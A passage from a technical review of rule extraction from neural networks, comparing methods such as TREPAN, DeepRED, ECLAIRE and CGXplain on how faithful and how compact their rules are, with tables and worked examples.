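| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

The next table gives the average number of internal nodes, then the number of symbols. A single-feature test counts as one symbol, and an m-of-n test counts as n symbols.

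| Problem | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 nodes, 20.8 symbols | 17.5 nodes, 17.5 symbols | 15.7 nodes, 48.8 symbols |
| Promoters | 9.2 nodes, 23.8 symbols | 11.2 nodes, 11.2 symbols | 12.6 nodes, 47.5 symbols |
| Protein coding | 10.0 nodes, 36.0 symbols | 155.0 nodes, 155.0 symbols | 66.0 nodes, 455.3 symbols |
| Voting | 11.2 nodes, 20.8 symbols | 20.1 nodes, 20.1 symbols | 19.2 nodes, 77.3 symbols |

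TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the others on all four problems, although the lead on promoters was not statistically significant. The protein-coding result is the most impressive, since a tree with ten nodes was more accurate than one with 155. But the size comparison isn't quite fair, because only TREPAN had a limit of 15 nodes. Craven and Shavlik pruned the other trees for accuracy and didn't test how accurate they would be at the same size.

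They also did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks, which would have been a useful baseline. On the voting data, the accuracies imply that C4.5 and the network agreed at least 81.4% of the time.

### What a larger limit bought

In his thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 internal nodes and required at least 10,000 inputs for each decision. He also refined the search for tests and used held-out training data to pick the most faithful tree from each series. Fidelity rose on all four problems.

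| Problem | Fidelity, 1996 paper | Size, 1996 paper | Fidelity, thesis | Size, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 nodes, 20.8 symbols | 96.0% | 10.7 nodes, 24.4 symbols |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 nodes, 23.8 symbols | 89.1% | 11.7 nodes, 105.5 symbols |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 10.0 nodes, 36.0 symbols | 94.1% | 9.0 nodes, 70.5 symbols |
| Voting | 95.9% | 11.2 nodes, 20.8 symbols | 96.8% | 11.5 nodes, 29.7 symbols |

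The number of nodes hardly changed, and on two problems it fell, but the tests became longer. On promoters, the average test grew from between two and three conditions to nine, so the tree had over four times as many symbols, while fidelity rose by 3.4 points. A limit on nodes therefore doesn't limit how much a person has to read. Several settings changed at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer tests.

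Craven describes a conflict between high fidelity and small trees, and leaves users to choose a compromise. The conflict was clearest for word stress, where fidelity kept rising as the tree grew. For promoters and telephone faults, adding nodes barely raised fidelity. Craven attributes the promoter result to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, which a small tree can't express.

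Some of the lost fidelity may not matter much in practice. Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that decided whether a lift should stop at a floor or continue. The tree had only four nodes and agreed with the network on 89% to 92% of decisions, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred when the network rated the two actions almost equally. But Craven measured agreement while the network controlled the lifts, so these figures don't show how well the lifts would run if the tree controlled them.

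### When the tree is right and the network is wrong

On promoters, the 1996 tree gave the correct answer more often (87.6%) than it gave the network's answer (85.7%). All four problems have two classes, so the published percentages determine how often the tree and the network were both right:

(A(f) + A(R) + F(R) − 1) / 2.

On promoters, the tree and the network were both right on 82.0% of cases. They agreed on 85.7%, so both must have been wrong on about 3.8%. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its errors. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. Someone using the promoter tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them.

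Zhou wanted researchers to choose between fidelity and accuracy because of such cases. He calls the first aim rule extraction "for" neural networks and the second rule extraction "using" neural networks. An algorithm he published with two colleagues in 2003 gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with some settings and the reverse with others, and the usual criteria offered no way to decide which was better.

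For the promoter tree, the relevant figure is 85.7% under the first aim and 87.6% under the second. The thesis results on promoters fit this distinction, with fidelity rising to 89.1% while accuracy slipped from 87.6% to 87.4%. The tree also repeated 59% of the network's errors, up from about 40%.

Zhou's conflict explains less than half of the missing fidelity, though. The 1996 tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of promoter cases. The tree was right and the network wrong in about 5.7% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 8.7%. Correcting the tree where the network was right would have improved both fidelity and accuracy. The two aims conflict only where the network is wrong, so the choice between them matters less when the network is more accurate.

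It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a simple copy will do better or worse than the network. Eshbaugh, who found that a linear model could match an insurance network closely and still predict costs poorly, also experimented with California house prices. He trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear model to its predictions. The linear model's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in the middle of the range and for the top 10% of incomes. In the middle, its typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, clearly worse than the network's 0.52. In the top 10%, its error was 0.84, somewhat better than the network's 0.93. This difference could not have been predicted from the linear model's fidelity.

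### Newer pedagogical methods

Fitting a tree to a network's predictions is still a standard baseline, and it often performs about as well as methods that use the network's weights. Recent work has mostly changed how the tree or rules are learned.

*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) adapts a tree learner to problems where some classes are much rarer than others. The learner labels each leaf with the class that has the lowest total cost of error, and errors on rare classes cost more. Suppose the network assigns 100 cases to a rare class and 900 to a common one. Under the CORTEX formula, calling a rare case common costs 10, and calling a common case rare costs about 1.1. A leaf with 10 rare cases and 80 common ones gets the rare label, because that label costs 89 and the common label costs 100. The tree then disagrees with the network on 80 of the 90 cases in that leaf. This can help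 draw attention to rare classes, but it sacrifices some fidelity by design.

Kopanja and colleagues tested CORTEX on networks for eight public data sets. For the networks with two hidden layers, it averaged 10 to 53 rules, with fidelity from 84% to almost 100%. An ordinary decision tree reached 100% fidelity on every data set but needed 16 to 175 rules. On wine classification, for example, CORTEX used 22 rules for 86% fidelity, while the ordinary tree used 144 for 100%. On mushrooms, an easy problem, CORTEX needed only 10 rules for 99.9%. RxREN, an older extraction method, produced two to eight rules but matched the networks only 11% to 63% of the time. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity.

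The 100% fidelity figures need caution because Kopanja and colleagues fitted the trees to the test data and appear to have measured fidelity on the same cases. A tree that keeps splitting can match almost any set of answers it was fitted to, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it would match the network on new inputs. Many of its rules may also serve only to memorise individual cases.

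*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers questions about a decision tree, such as what would have to change for a person to get a different result. The tree can stand in for a more complex model, but then its fidelity to that model limits how good the answers are. In the main example, the complex model was XGBoost (a combination of many decision trees), not a neural network, and it predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

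A tree three tests deep, which has at most seven internal nodes, matched the model on 92.1% of unseen cases. Fidelity rose to 94.0% at a depth of four and 94.8% at a depth of five. Each extra level can double the size of the tree, so the last 0.8 points could take up to 16 more tests. The fidelity of depth-3 trees varied widely across four credit data sets, from 76.7% to 98.3%.

State and colleagues' REASONX also gives no rule for a case if the tree's prediction differs from the model's or its confidence is too low. With a minimum confidence of 95%, the depth-3 tree provided rules for 70% of the income cases and the depth-5 tree for 76%. Withholding rules shows users some of the tree's limitations but leaves many cases unexplained.

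### Does NeuroRule remove the trade-off?

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) dispute the idea that a model has to lose performance to become explainable. Their method treats the network as a black box and evolves rule sets by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. One version selects only for agreement with the network, while another also selects for few conditions. The method is unrelated to the 1995 NeuroRule of Lu, Setiono and Liu, which pruned a network and read rules from its hidden units.

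The researchers tested both versions on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. Selecting only for agreement produced rule sets averaging 39 to 197 conditions. Selecting for brevity as well reduced the averages to between 1.5 and 13.9, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. In one diabetes experiment, the average fell from 103 conditions to about six, while accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.4%. The researchers think the limit on size prevented the rules from fitting noise.

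This is good evidence that long rule sets can contain a lot of useless material. It doesn't show that short rules describe the network equally well, because Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy on the test data, not fidelity. In the diabetes experiment, the network was 74.9% accurate and the short rules 72.4%, so fidelity could be anywhere from about 47% to 97.5%. In one breast cancer experiment, the network classified all the ordinary test cases correctly, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% was also their fidelity.

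The difference between the two aims is clearest in the results on unusual patients, those with extreme values on some measurement. In the same breast cancer experiment, the network's accuracy on these patients fell to 75.9%, while the short rules were right 92.5% of the time. The rules did very well as a replacement for the network, but they must have disagreed with it on at least 16.6% of these patients, so they were a poor guide to its behavior.

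## What happened when rules were extracted from deep networks?

Deep networks have several hidden layers, and most decompositional methods from the 1990s could handle only one. Black-box methods such as TREPAN work on deep networks unchanged, but researchers still wanted to use the hidden layers. A deep network breaks a problem into stages, and rules that followed those stages might describe the network more accurately, or more briefly, than a tree that relates inputs directly to outputs.

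### CRED: one layer described by another

The main decompositional methods for deep networks grew out of CRED, which Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED uses the tree learner C4.5 to choose where to split each hidden unit's activations, rather than treating the unit as on or off.

Zilke's master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, gives a small example of how CRED extracts rules. CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activations of two hidden units, h1 and h2, along with the network's answers. It then grows a decision tree that predicts those answers from the activations. One path through the tree gives the rule "IF h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1".

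Next, CRED grows a separate tree for each term in the rule, to predict from the network's inputs whether the term holds. The inputs in the example are a number, i0, and a category, i1, and the trees give four rules:

- h2 > 0.5 if i0 > 0.5
- h2 > 0.5 if i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = a
- h2 > 0.5 if i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = b
- h1 ≤ 0.6 if i0 ≤ 0.4

CRED replaces the hidden units in the original rule by combining each way of making "h2 > 0.5" true with each way of making "h1 ≤ 0.6" true. That gives 3 × 1 = 3 candidates. One of them requires i0 to be above 0.5 and no more than 0.4, which is impossible, so CRED deletes it. The other two require i0 ≤ 0.5 and i0 ≤ 0.4, so CRED drops the weaker condition, i0 ≤ 0.5. The two remaining rules assign class 1 if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = a, or if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = b.

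### DeepRED: the same steps at every layer

In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) extended CRED to any number of hidden layers. They knew of no earlier extraction algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on deep networks. DeepRED deals with one class at a time. For a network with two hidden layers, it works as follows:

1. Grow a tree that predicts, from the activations in the second hidden layer, whether the network chooses the class. Turn the tree into rules.
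2. List the different terms in those rules. For each term, grow a tree that predicts from the first hidden layer whether the term holds.
3. List the terms in the new rules, and grow a tree for each one from the network's inputs.
4. Substitute the rules from step 2 into the rules from step 1, so that the rules for the class refer to the first hidden layer. Delete impossible rules and redundant terms.
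5. Substitute the rules from step 3 in the same way, so that the rules refer only to the inputs, and delete impossible rules and redundant terms again.

Each extra hidden layer requires another round of trees and another substitution. Hidden units that appear in none of the trees drop out.

DeepRED can also prune the inputs before extracting rules, using a technique from the black-box method RxREN. It leaves out each input in turn and measures how much the network's accuracy falls, then removes the least important inputs until accuracy has dropped by a set amount. Zilke and colleagues tried limits of 5% and 10%. Pruning sets the weights from the removed inputs to zero without retraining, so DeepRED extracts rules from a slightly different network.

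Each tree only approximates its term, and the errors can accumulate. If a premise has three terms and the tree for each is wrong on 2% of inputs, the premise can be wrong on up to 6%, and the next layer then adds more errors. Trees that test one value at a time are also poorly suited to approximating units that use weighted sums. Zilke points out that a single unit can compute whether one number is at least as large as another, but C4.5 might need a separate split for every training example to do the same. This problem can occur at every layer in DeepRED, but only once in TREPAN, between the inputs and the output.

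### How substitution multiplies the rules

Suppose every premise has three terms, and the tree for each term gives four rules. Substituting these rules into a single rule about the last hidden layer produces one rule for each combination of replacements, or 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. Each has nine terms, because three terms replace each of the original three.

The second substitution multiplies the number of rules far more, because it starts from longer premises. Each of the 64 rules has nine terms, and each term has four possible replacements, so each rule becomes 4⁹ = 262,144 rules. The total is about 16.8 million.

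| Hidden layers | Rules | Terms per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 9 |
| 2 | 16,777,216 | 27 |
| 3 | about 3 × 10²³ | 81 |

These figures are for one starting rule, before DeepRED deletes anything. It can delete a great deal if the network has few inputs. With five numerical inputs, a rule with 27 terms must use some inputs many times, and many of those conditions will contradict each other. A surviving rule needs at most a lower and an upper limit for each input, so at most ten terms. Contradictions are less likely when the terms can draw on hundreds of inputs.

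DeepRED also has to generate the combinations at each stage before it can delete the impossible ones. In the tests, it usually ran out of memory during merging.

### What DeepRED managed to extract

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five small networks. One recognised a single handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and had hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Another recognised a letter of the alphabet from 16 measurements and had hidden layers of 40 and 30 units. Two more had learned artificial formulas with five inputs. The researchers built the last network by hand, with five hidden layers, to compute the XOR of eight inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

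They varied the amount of pruning, the number of training examples and when the trees stopped growing. Each run could use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours on a computing cluster. DeepRED exceeded one of these limits in 65 of 141 runs, or 46%. One of the artificial networks had only five inputs and 15 hidden units, yet DeepRED failed on it in 25 of 36 runs.

For comparison, the researchers also fitted an ordinary C4.5 tree to the network's predictions on the training examples. Unlike TREPAN, this black-box baseline made no extra queries to the network.

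#### MNIST

DeepRED finished only four of its 21 MNIST runs, and all four used pruning. One run without pruning extracted 275,104 rules from a tenth of the training data, but it reached the 24-hour limit before the program could calculate how often the rules agreed with the network.

Even the runs that finished gave poor results. One rule set had 120,426 terms and a fidelity of about 94%. The baseline reached about the same fidelity with eight terms, and about 96% with 271. DeepRED also produced a single one-term rule, which agreed with the network 87% of the time.

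#### Eight-input XOR

On XOR, DeepRED matched the network perfectly, while the baseline never did better than chance. DeepRED produced 128 rules with eight terms each. That makes 1,024 terms in total, the fewest possible for plain rules that express this function.

The baseline failed because C4.5 chooses one test at a time, and no single input variable helps predict the output of XOR. It would have needed all 256 possible input combinations. DeepRED needed only the 150 in the training set because the network computes XOR on pairs of inputs and then combines the results in pairs. To describe the part of the network that handles x1 and x2, DeepRED needs only the four combinations of those two inputs, regardless of the other six values.

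Zilke and colleagues illustrate this with a four-input version. The examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 cover every combination of the first two inputs, of the last two inputs, and of the two intermediate results. In the best case, these four examples are therefore enough to work out the answer for all 16 input combinations.

This is the clearest demonstration that hidden layers can contain information that a tree learner would not find from the same examples. But the researchers set the network's weights by hand because training a network on this problem was difficult. A trained network might not divide the computation so neatly.

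#### Two artificial formulas

The artificial formulas gave mixed results. The first assigns an example to a class if any of these conditions holds:

- x1 = x2
- x1 > x2 and x3 > 0.4
- x3 > x4 > x5 and x2 > 0

DeepRED described the network trained on this formula with four rules and 12 terms, at a fidelity of about 93%. A comparable result from the baseline had 35 rules and 265 terms, at a fidelity of about 92%.

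However, DeepRED's rules leave out the last condition, because pruning had removed x4 and x5. The network had clearly learned something close to that condition, since it was 99.4% accurate. Given how the researchers generated the inputs, the last condition alone decides the class in about 7% of cases, roughly the share in which the rules disagree with the network. Someone reading the 12 terms could not tell that the network compares x3, x4 and x5 with each other.

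The second formula replaces the last condition with x5 > 0.8, which a tree can test directly. On this network, the baseline was much more faithful than DeepRED and used fewer terms. Zilke and colleagues could not explain why the hidden layers were so unhelpful here. They were also surprised that more training examples often lowered DeepRED's fidelity.

### ECLAIRE: replacing whole premises

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) extracted rules from networks that predict breast cancer subtypes, and combined them with rules from other sources so that clinicians could check them. Their extraction algorithm, REM-D, is a more efficient version of DeepRED. It uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. But it still replaces one term at a time, so the number of rules still multiplies.

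Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ECLAIRE, which replaces a whole premise at once:

1. For each hidden layer, grow a tree that predicts the network's final answer from that layer's activations. Turn the tree into rules.
2. For each rule, mark every training example according to whether it satisfies the whole premise.
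3. Grow another tree that predicts these marks from the network's inputs.
4. Turn each path that ends in "the premise holds" into a rule for the original rule's class.
5. Pool the rules from all the layers and decide each case by majority vote.

When a premise has two terms whose trees give N₁ and N₂ rules, DeepRED produces N₁ × N₂ rules. ECLAIRE replaces each whole premise using a single tree, so two premises whose trees give N₁ and N₂ rules produce only N₁ + N₂. The three-term premise that became 64 rules in the earlier example would become four if its tree gave four rules. ECLAIRE also goes directly from each hidden layer to the inputs, so it never substitutes into a rule set that earlier substitutions have enlarged. If each of three hidden layers gives 20 rules and each rule has four replacements, the final set has 3 × 20 × 4 = 240 rules.

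ECLAIRE is faster because it doesn't retrace the network's computation. DeepRED tries to describe how each layer depends on the one before it, whereas ECLAIRE treats the layers as different representations of the same training examples. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare the benefit to that of a random forest, which combines many trees to reduce the errors of any one of them. The majority vote makes the result harder to read, because a reader can't tell the answer from one matching rule if other rules can outvote it.

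### The comparison on six tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with a black-box baseline that fits C5.0 to the network's predictions. In their XOR task, each example has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depends only on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. The other tasks were two breast cancer predictions (whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, and which of two types it is), two particle physics problems (MAGIC and MiniBooNE), and recognising all 26 letters.

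The table gives average fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | Black-box C5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature XOR | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 88.2%, 3,337 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
| Tumour receptors | 93.0%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 92.3%, 1,573 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
| Tumour type | 89.3%, 13 rules | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 71 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules |
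| MAGIC | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 81.1%, 3,617 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1%, 151 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 87.3%, 1,183 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |
| Letters | 60.3%, 468 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 4.0%, 13,144 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

For each method and task, the researchers tried several limits on tree growth and reported the one that did best on the test data. This probably makes all the fidelity figures slightly too high.

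ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as the older decompositional methods on every task, and usually produced far fewer rules. The sizes of its rule sets were also more predictable. On XOR, the standard deviation of DeepRED's rule count across splits of the data was about 16,000, which was larger than the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the way DeepRED works. Tree learners are sensitive to small changes in the data, and DeepRED multiplies the resulting differences together.

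On letters, DeepRED and REM-D produced more than 13,000 rules that did about as well as random guessing. To finish within the six-hour limit, the researchers had to stop the trees from splitting any group with less than about 30% of the training examples. ECLAIRE did much better, but it matched the network only 55.7% of the time, and the network was 95% accurate. With 26 classes, each premise covers only a small share of the examples, and the researchers think C5.0 struggled to learn such rare cases.

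The tumour-type results are little help in judging any of the methods, because 91.3% of patients in that data set have the same type, so always predicting that type would be 91.3% accurate. All the extracted rule sets were less accurate than that, and the network was very slightly less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prefer to judge this task by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients of one type above patients of the other. By that measure, ECLAIRE scored 77.4%, against 72.5% for the black-box tree and 88.4% for the network.

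### What did reading the hidden layers gain?

ECLAIRE's fidelity was 38 points higher than the black-box tree's on XOR, between 0.1 and 2 points higher on the next four tasks, and almost five points lower on letters. It used more rules on every task. On MiniBooNE, its fidelity was half a point higher, but it used nearly ten times as many rules and took about 49 minutes, compared with less than a minute and a half for the black-box tree.

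Many of ECLAIRE's rules were also unnecessary. With half of the MiniBooNE training data, it produced about half as many rules and lost no more than half a point of fidelity. At worst, it would then need about 740 rules to match the fidelity that the black-box tree reached with 151. Using only every third hidden layer also halved the rule set with very little loss, which suggests that the layers contained largely the same information.

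#### XOR without the hidden layers

The large gain on XOR looks like strong evidence that reading the hidden layers helps. The network had learned that only the first two features matter, and ECLAIRE's rules rarely used any others. The black-box tree gave the same answer for every input.

But four rules are enough for this task, one for each combination of the first two features being above or below 0.5. They would agree with the network whenever it was right, which was 96.6% of the time. So these four rules would describe the network more faithfully than ECLAIRE's 87, and they could be found without access to the hidden layers.

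*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) came close to finding the rules for two-feature XOR with a black-box method. It replaced the C5.0 tree learner with column generation, an optimisation technique that can search a huge set of possible rules without listing them all. Column generation chooses a whole rule set, with a penalty for each rule and each term, so it doesn't need a single informative test to start from. It averaged 3.6 rules and 92.4% fidelity, while Bayesian Rule Sets, another black-box rule learner, reached 91.3% with nine rules. C5.0 had failed because of how it searches for rules, and a better search fixed the problem.

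The result was similar on the Letters dataset. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with another tree learner, CART, the black-box method's fidelity rose from 60.3% to 85.2%, with 1,094 rules. Adding the hidden layers, with ECLAIRE, raised fidelity by only another 0.1 points, to 85.3%, and took 3,706 rules. A version of ECLAIRE that also learned rules directly from the inputs reached 88.8%, but it needed about 4,800 rules averaging 12 terms each.

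#### Adding hidden layers only where they help

CGXplain also has a decompositional version, which measures more directly what the hidden layers add. It starts with the black-box rule set and finds cases where these rules disagree with the network. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the disagreements from the layer's activations, then translates those rules into conditions on the inputs. It keeps a new rule only if adding it raises fidelity. If none does, the result is the same as the black-box version.

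| Task | Black-box CGXplain | With hidden layers | Gain in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature XOR | 92.4%, 3.6 rules | 92.4%, 3.6 rules | 0 |
| Tumour receptors | 93.7%, 4.2 rules | 94.7%, 5.9 rules | 1.0 points |
| Tumour type | 89.1%, 5.2 rules | 89.6%, 6.8 rules | 0.5 points |
| MAGIC | 90.4%, 5.0 rules | 91.5%, 7.4 rules | 1.1 points |
| Loan repayment | 91.1%, 3.6 rules | 92.4%, 5.1 rules | 1.3 points |

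The hidden layers added nothing on XOR, where they had seemed most valuable. On the other tasks, they added about half a point to 1.3 points, with roughly two more rules. The gain was clearly larger than the variation between the five data splits only on loan repayment, where the network was just over 70% accurate. Hemker and colleagues found that the gain tended to grow with the network's error rate, and concluded that black-box extraction is sufficient for easy tasks while decomposition is more useful for hard ones.

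CGXplain's results also show that much of the size of earlier rule sets came from the extraction methods, not the networks. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE reached 87.4% fidelity with about 392 rules and 1,513 terms, while CGXplain reached 91.5% with 7.4 rules and 11.6 terms. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which writes rules over the units of a single chosen layer, also needed only six rules on MAGIC, with 90.8% fidelity.

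But some conflict between size and fidelity remained. RIPPER, another black-box rule learner, matched the MAGIC network 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for black-box CGXplain, but it used 152 rules where CGXplain used five. None of the methods that Hemker and colleagues tested gained those 1.5 points with fewer rules, though a different method might have.

#### Whether the rules use the same inputs as the network

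Rules can also agree with a network while relying on different inputs. If two measurements nearly always rise and fall together, a rule that tests one can match a network that uses the other. Someone reading the rule would then be wrong about which measurement affects the network, and measuring fidelity on ordinary data would not reveal the mistake.

Hemker and colleagues tried to check for this by ranking the inputs according to their importance in the rules. They compared the ranking with those from SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a network's individual predictions. CGXplain's rankings were closer to these estimates than ECLAIRE's on every data set. This is only indirect evidence, because SHAP and LIME are approximations too.

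Over repeated runs on the same network, CGXplain produced identical rules, while ECLAIRE's rules changed with the random seed. When two runs produce different rules for the same network, it's hard to know which rules reflect something about the network itself.

### Leaving the rules in layers

DeepRED extracts rules for how each layer depends on the one before it, but loses this information when it merges the rules. Zilke considered marking which parts of the final rules came from which hidden units, so that readers could follow the network's intermediate steps. He left the idea for future work, partly because it would make the rules longer and more numerous.

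In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) grow trees from layer to layer, much as DeepRED does, but leave the resulting rules linked in a logic program instead of merging them. A solver can then follow the links to find the answer for any input.

This removes the multiplication. In the example with four rules per term, the program for two hidden layers has the original rule, 12 rules for its three terms, and 144 rules for the 36 terms in those 12 rules. That makes 157 rules, even if no two terms are the same, compared with 16.8 million after substitution. Substitution produces so many because every rule must refer directly to the inputs.

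Trieu and Son illustrate the method on a small network that computes XOR on two inputs. Write A for a unit in the second hidden layer and B for a unit in the first. With the thresholds rounded, the program has six rules:

- The answer is 0 if A ≤ −0.372.
- The answer is 1 if the program can't establish that A ≤ −0.372.
- A ≤ −0.372 if B ≤ 0.223.
- A ≤ −0.372 if B > 0.746.
- B ≤ 0.223 if both inputs are off.
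- B > 0.746 if both inputs are on.

It's easy to see from these rules that the answer is 0 when the inputs are the same. They also show how the network reaches that answer, with B low when both inputs are off and high when both are on. In a larger network, readers would have to keep track of many more units whose meanings they don't know. Trieu and Son report that the program grows in proportion to the network and acknowledge that it might be difficult to inspect by eye. They don't give the number of rules for their larger experiments.

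Those experiments used networks with a single hidden layer, so they don't test the method on deep networks. On the ten-feature version of two-feature XOR, the best program was 94% accurate and its network 96.3%. When the class depended on three features, the best program was 83.4% accurate and its network 91.9%. An ordinary decision tree learned from the data was 52.3% accurate on the three-feature task.

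Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean how close the program's accuracy is to the network's, not how often their outputs agree. The rate of agreement could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% on the two-feature task and from 75.3% to 91.5% on the three-feature task.

Unlike a black-box method, the layered rules could be used to identify which hidden units had the most influence. Trieu and Son scored the hidden units in the three-feature network by how often they appeared in the program, and found that only a few of the 128 had much influence. They then trained a new network with ten hidden units. It was 92.1% accurate, about the same as the original, and the program extracted from it was 82.8% accurate.

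## Can a layer be chosen, or a network trained, so that short rules fit?

DeepRED and its successors took each trained network as it was and treated its hidden layers alike. Other researchers have looked for the layers that short rules describe best, or have trained networks so that short rules fit them.

### Scoring one rule for each unit

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how simple and how faithful rules could be at each layer of several image classifiers. They described each unit with one m-of-n rule about the units feeding into it, and chose the rule R with the lowest value of

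L(R) = E(R) + βC(R).

E(R) is the share of inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, C(R) is the rule's complexity, and β sets the penalty for complexity. When β = 0, the search returns the most faithful rule, however complex. A very large β leads it to return a single condition or a rule that always gives the same answer.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure the complexity of an m-of-n rule by counting the terms it would have if written out as plain rules. The count is m times the number of ways to choose m conditions from n, so a 3-of-5 rule counts as 30 terms. They divide the logarithm of this count by the logarithm of the largest count possible for the unit's inputs, which gives a complexity score, C(R), between 0 and 1. For a unit with 128 inputs, a 3-of-9 rule scores about 0.06, while a rule that scores 0.7 has to list at least about 90 of the inputs.

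The search for a rule has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold for the unit, so that whether it is "on" gives as much information as possible about the network's final answer.
2. Choose a threshold for each input to the unit, so that exceeding it gives as much information as possible about whether the unit is on. Negate the condition if the input's weight is negative.
3. Rank the conditions by the size of their weights.
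4. Take the top condition, then the top two, the top three and so on. Try every value of m for each list, and keep the rule with the lowest L(R).

The ranking makes the search fast because, with 128 inputs, it leaves 8,256 rules to try instead of an exponential number. The best m-of-n rule is certain to be among them if the inputs can take every combination of values, but real activations are often correlated, so the search can miss it. On small networks, the rules it found were about half a point to three points less accurate than rules of similar complexity from CORELS, a slower method that guarantees an optimal rule list.

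One unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing illustrates the effect of β. The most faithful rule for this unit was 5-of-13, which would take 6,435 terms to write out. A mild penalty changed the rule to 3-of-4, which takes 12 terms and has about 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty left a single condition, with about five times the error.

### Which layers had short rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained three networks to recognise MNIST digits. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, then a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per digit. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. The 128-unit layer was usually the hardest to describe, and even the most complex rules for it made many errors. They suspect that many of its inputs individually matter too little to be included in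 a rule but together have a large effect.

The final layer was much easier. The table gives the average complexity of its rules and how often they agreed with the units, for the MNIST network and two others.

| Data set | No penalty (β = 0) | Mild penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | complexity 0.03, agreement 100% | complexity 0.024, agreement 99.9% |
| MNIST | complexity 0.7, agreement 99.6% | complexity 0.06, agreement 98.7% |
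| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | complexity 0.28, agreement 99.3% | complexity 0.06, agreement 98.8% |

On MNIST, accepting 0.9 points less agreement was therefore enough to reduce the rules from dozens of conditions to about the complexity of a 3-of-9 rule. The complexity of the most faithful rule was a very poor indicator of how simple a nearly faithful rule could be.

The 98.7% is less impressive than it looks because each rule covers only one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so a rule that always answered "not this digit" would be right about 90% of the time. Ten rules that are each wrong on 1.3% of images could also make at least one error on as many as 13% of them.

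Agreement on ordinary images is also weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified every one. When they replaced the final layer with their most complex rules, the resulting model classified 376 of them correctly. The rules may therefore be a useful defence against such attacks, but they disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of the altered images.

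How well short rules fit also depended on the type of unit. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so its output can keep growing. The output of a tanh unit levels off near −1 and 1. The lowest achievable error was about the same for both types, but in the first three layers the rules for the tanh network could be made much simpler before their errors rose significantly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think the levelling off leaves fewer inputs that matter only slightly.

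The final layer was not always easy to describe. In the third MNIST network, the inner layers were first trained as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a final layer was then trained on top. The inner layers were generally easier to describe than those in the other two networks, but no rules of any complexity described the final layer accurately. The final layer is therefore a good first choice for ordinary classifiers, but it does not work for every network.

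### Why rules for each layer don't explain the whole network

Even accurate rules for every layer would not give a short account of the whole network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each layer's rules on the network's own activations, so errors in one layer's rules never affected the next. If the rules were chained together, those errors could accumulate, as they can in DeepRED.

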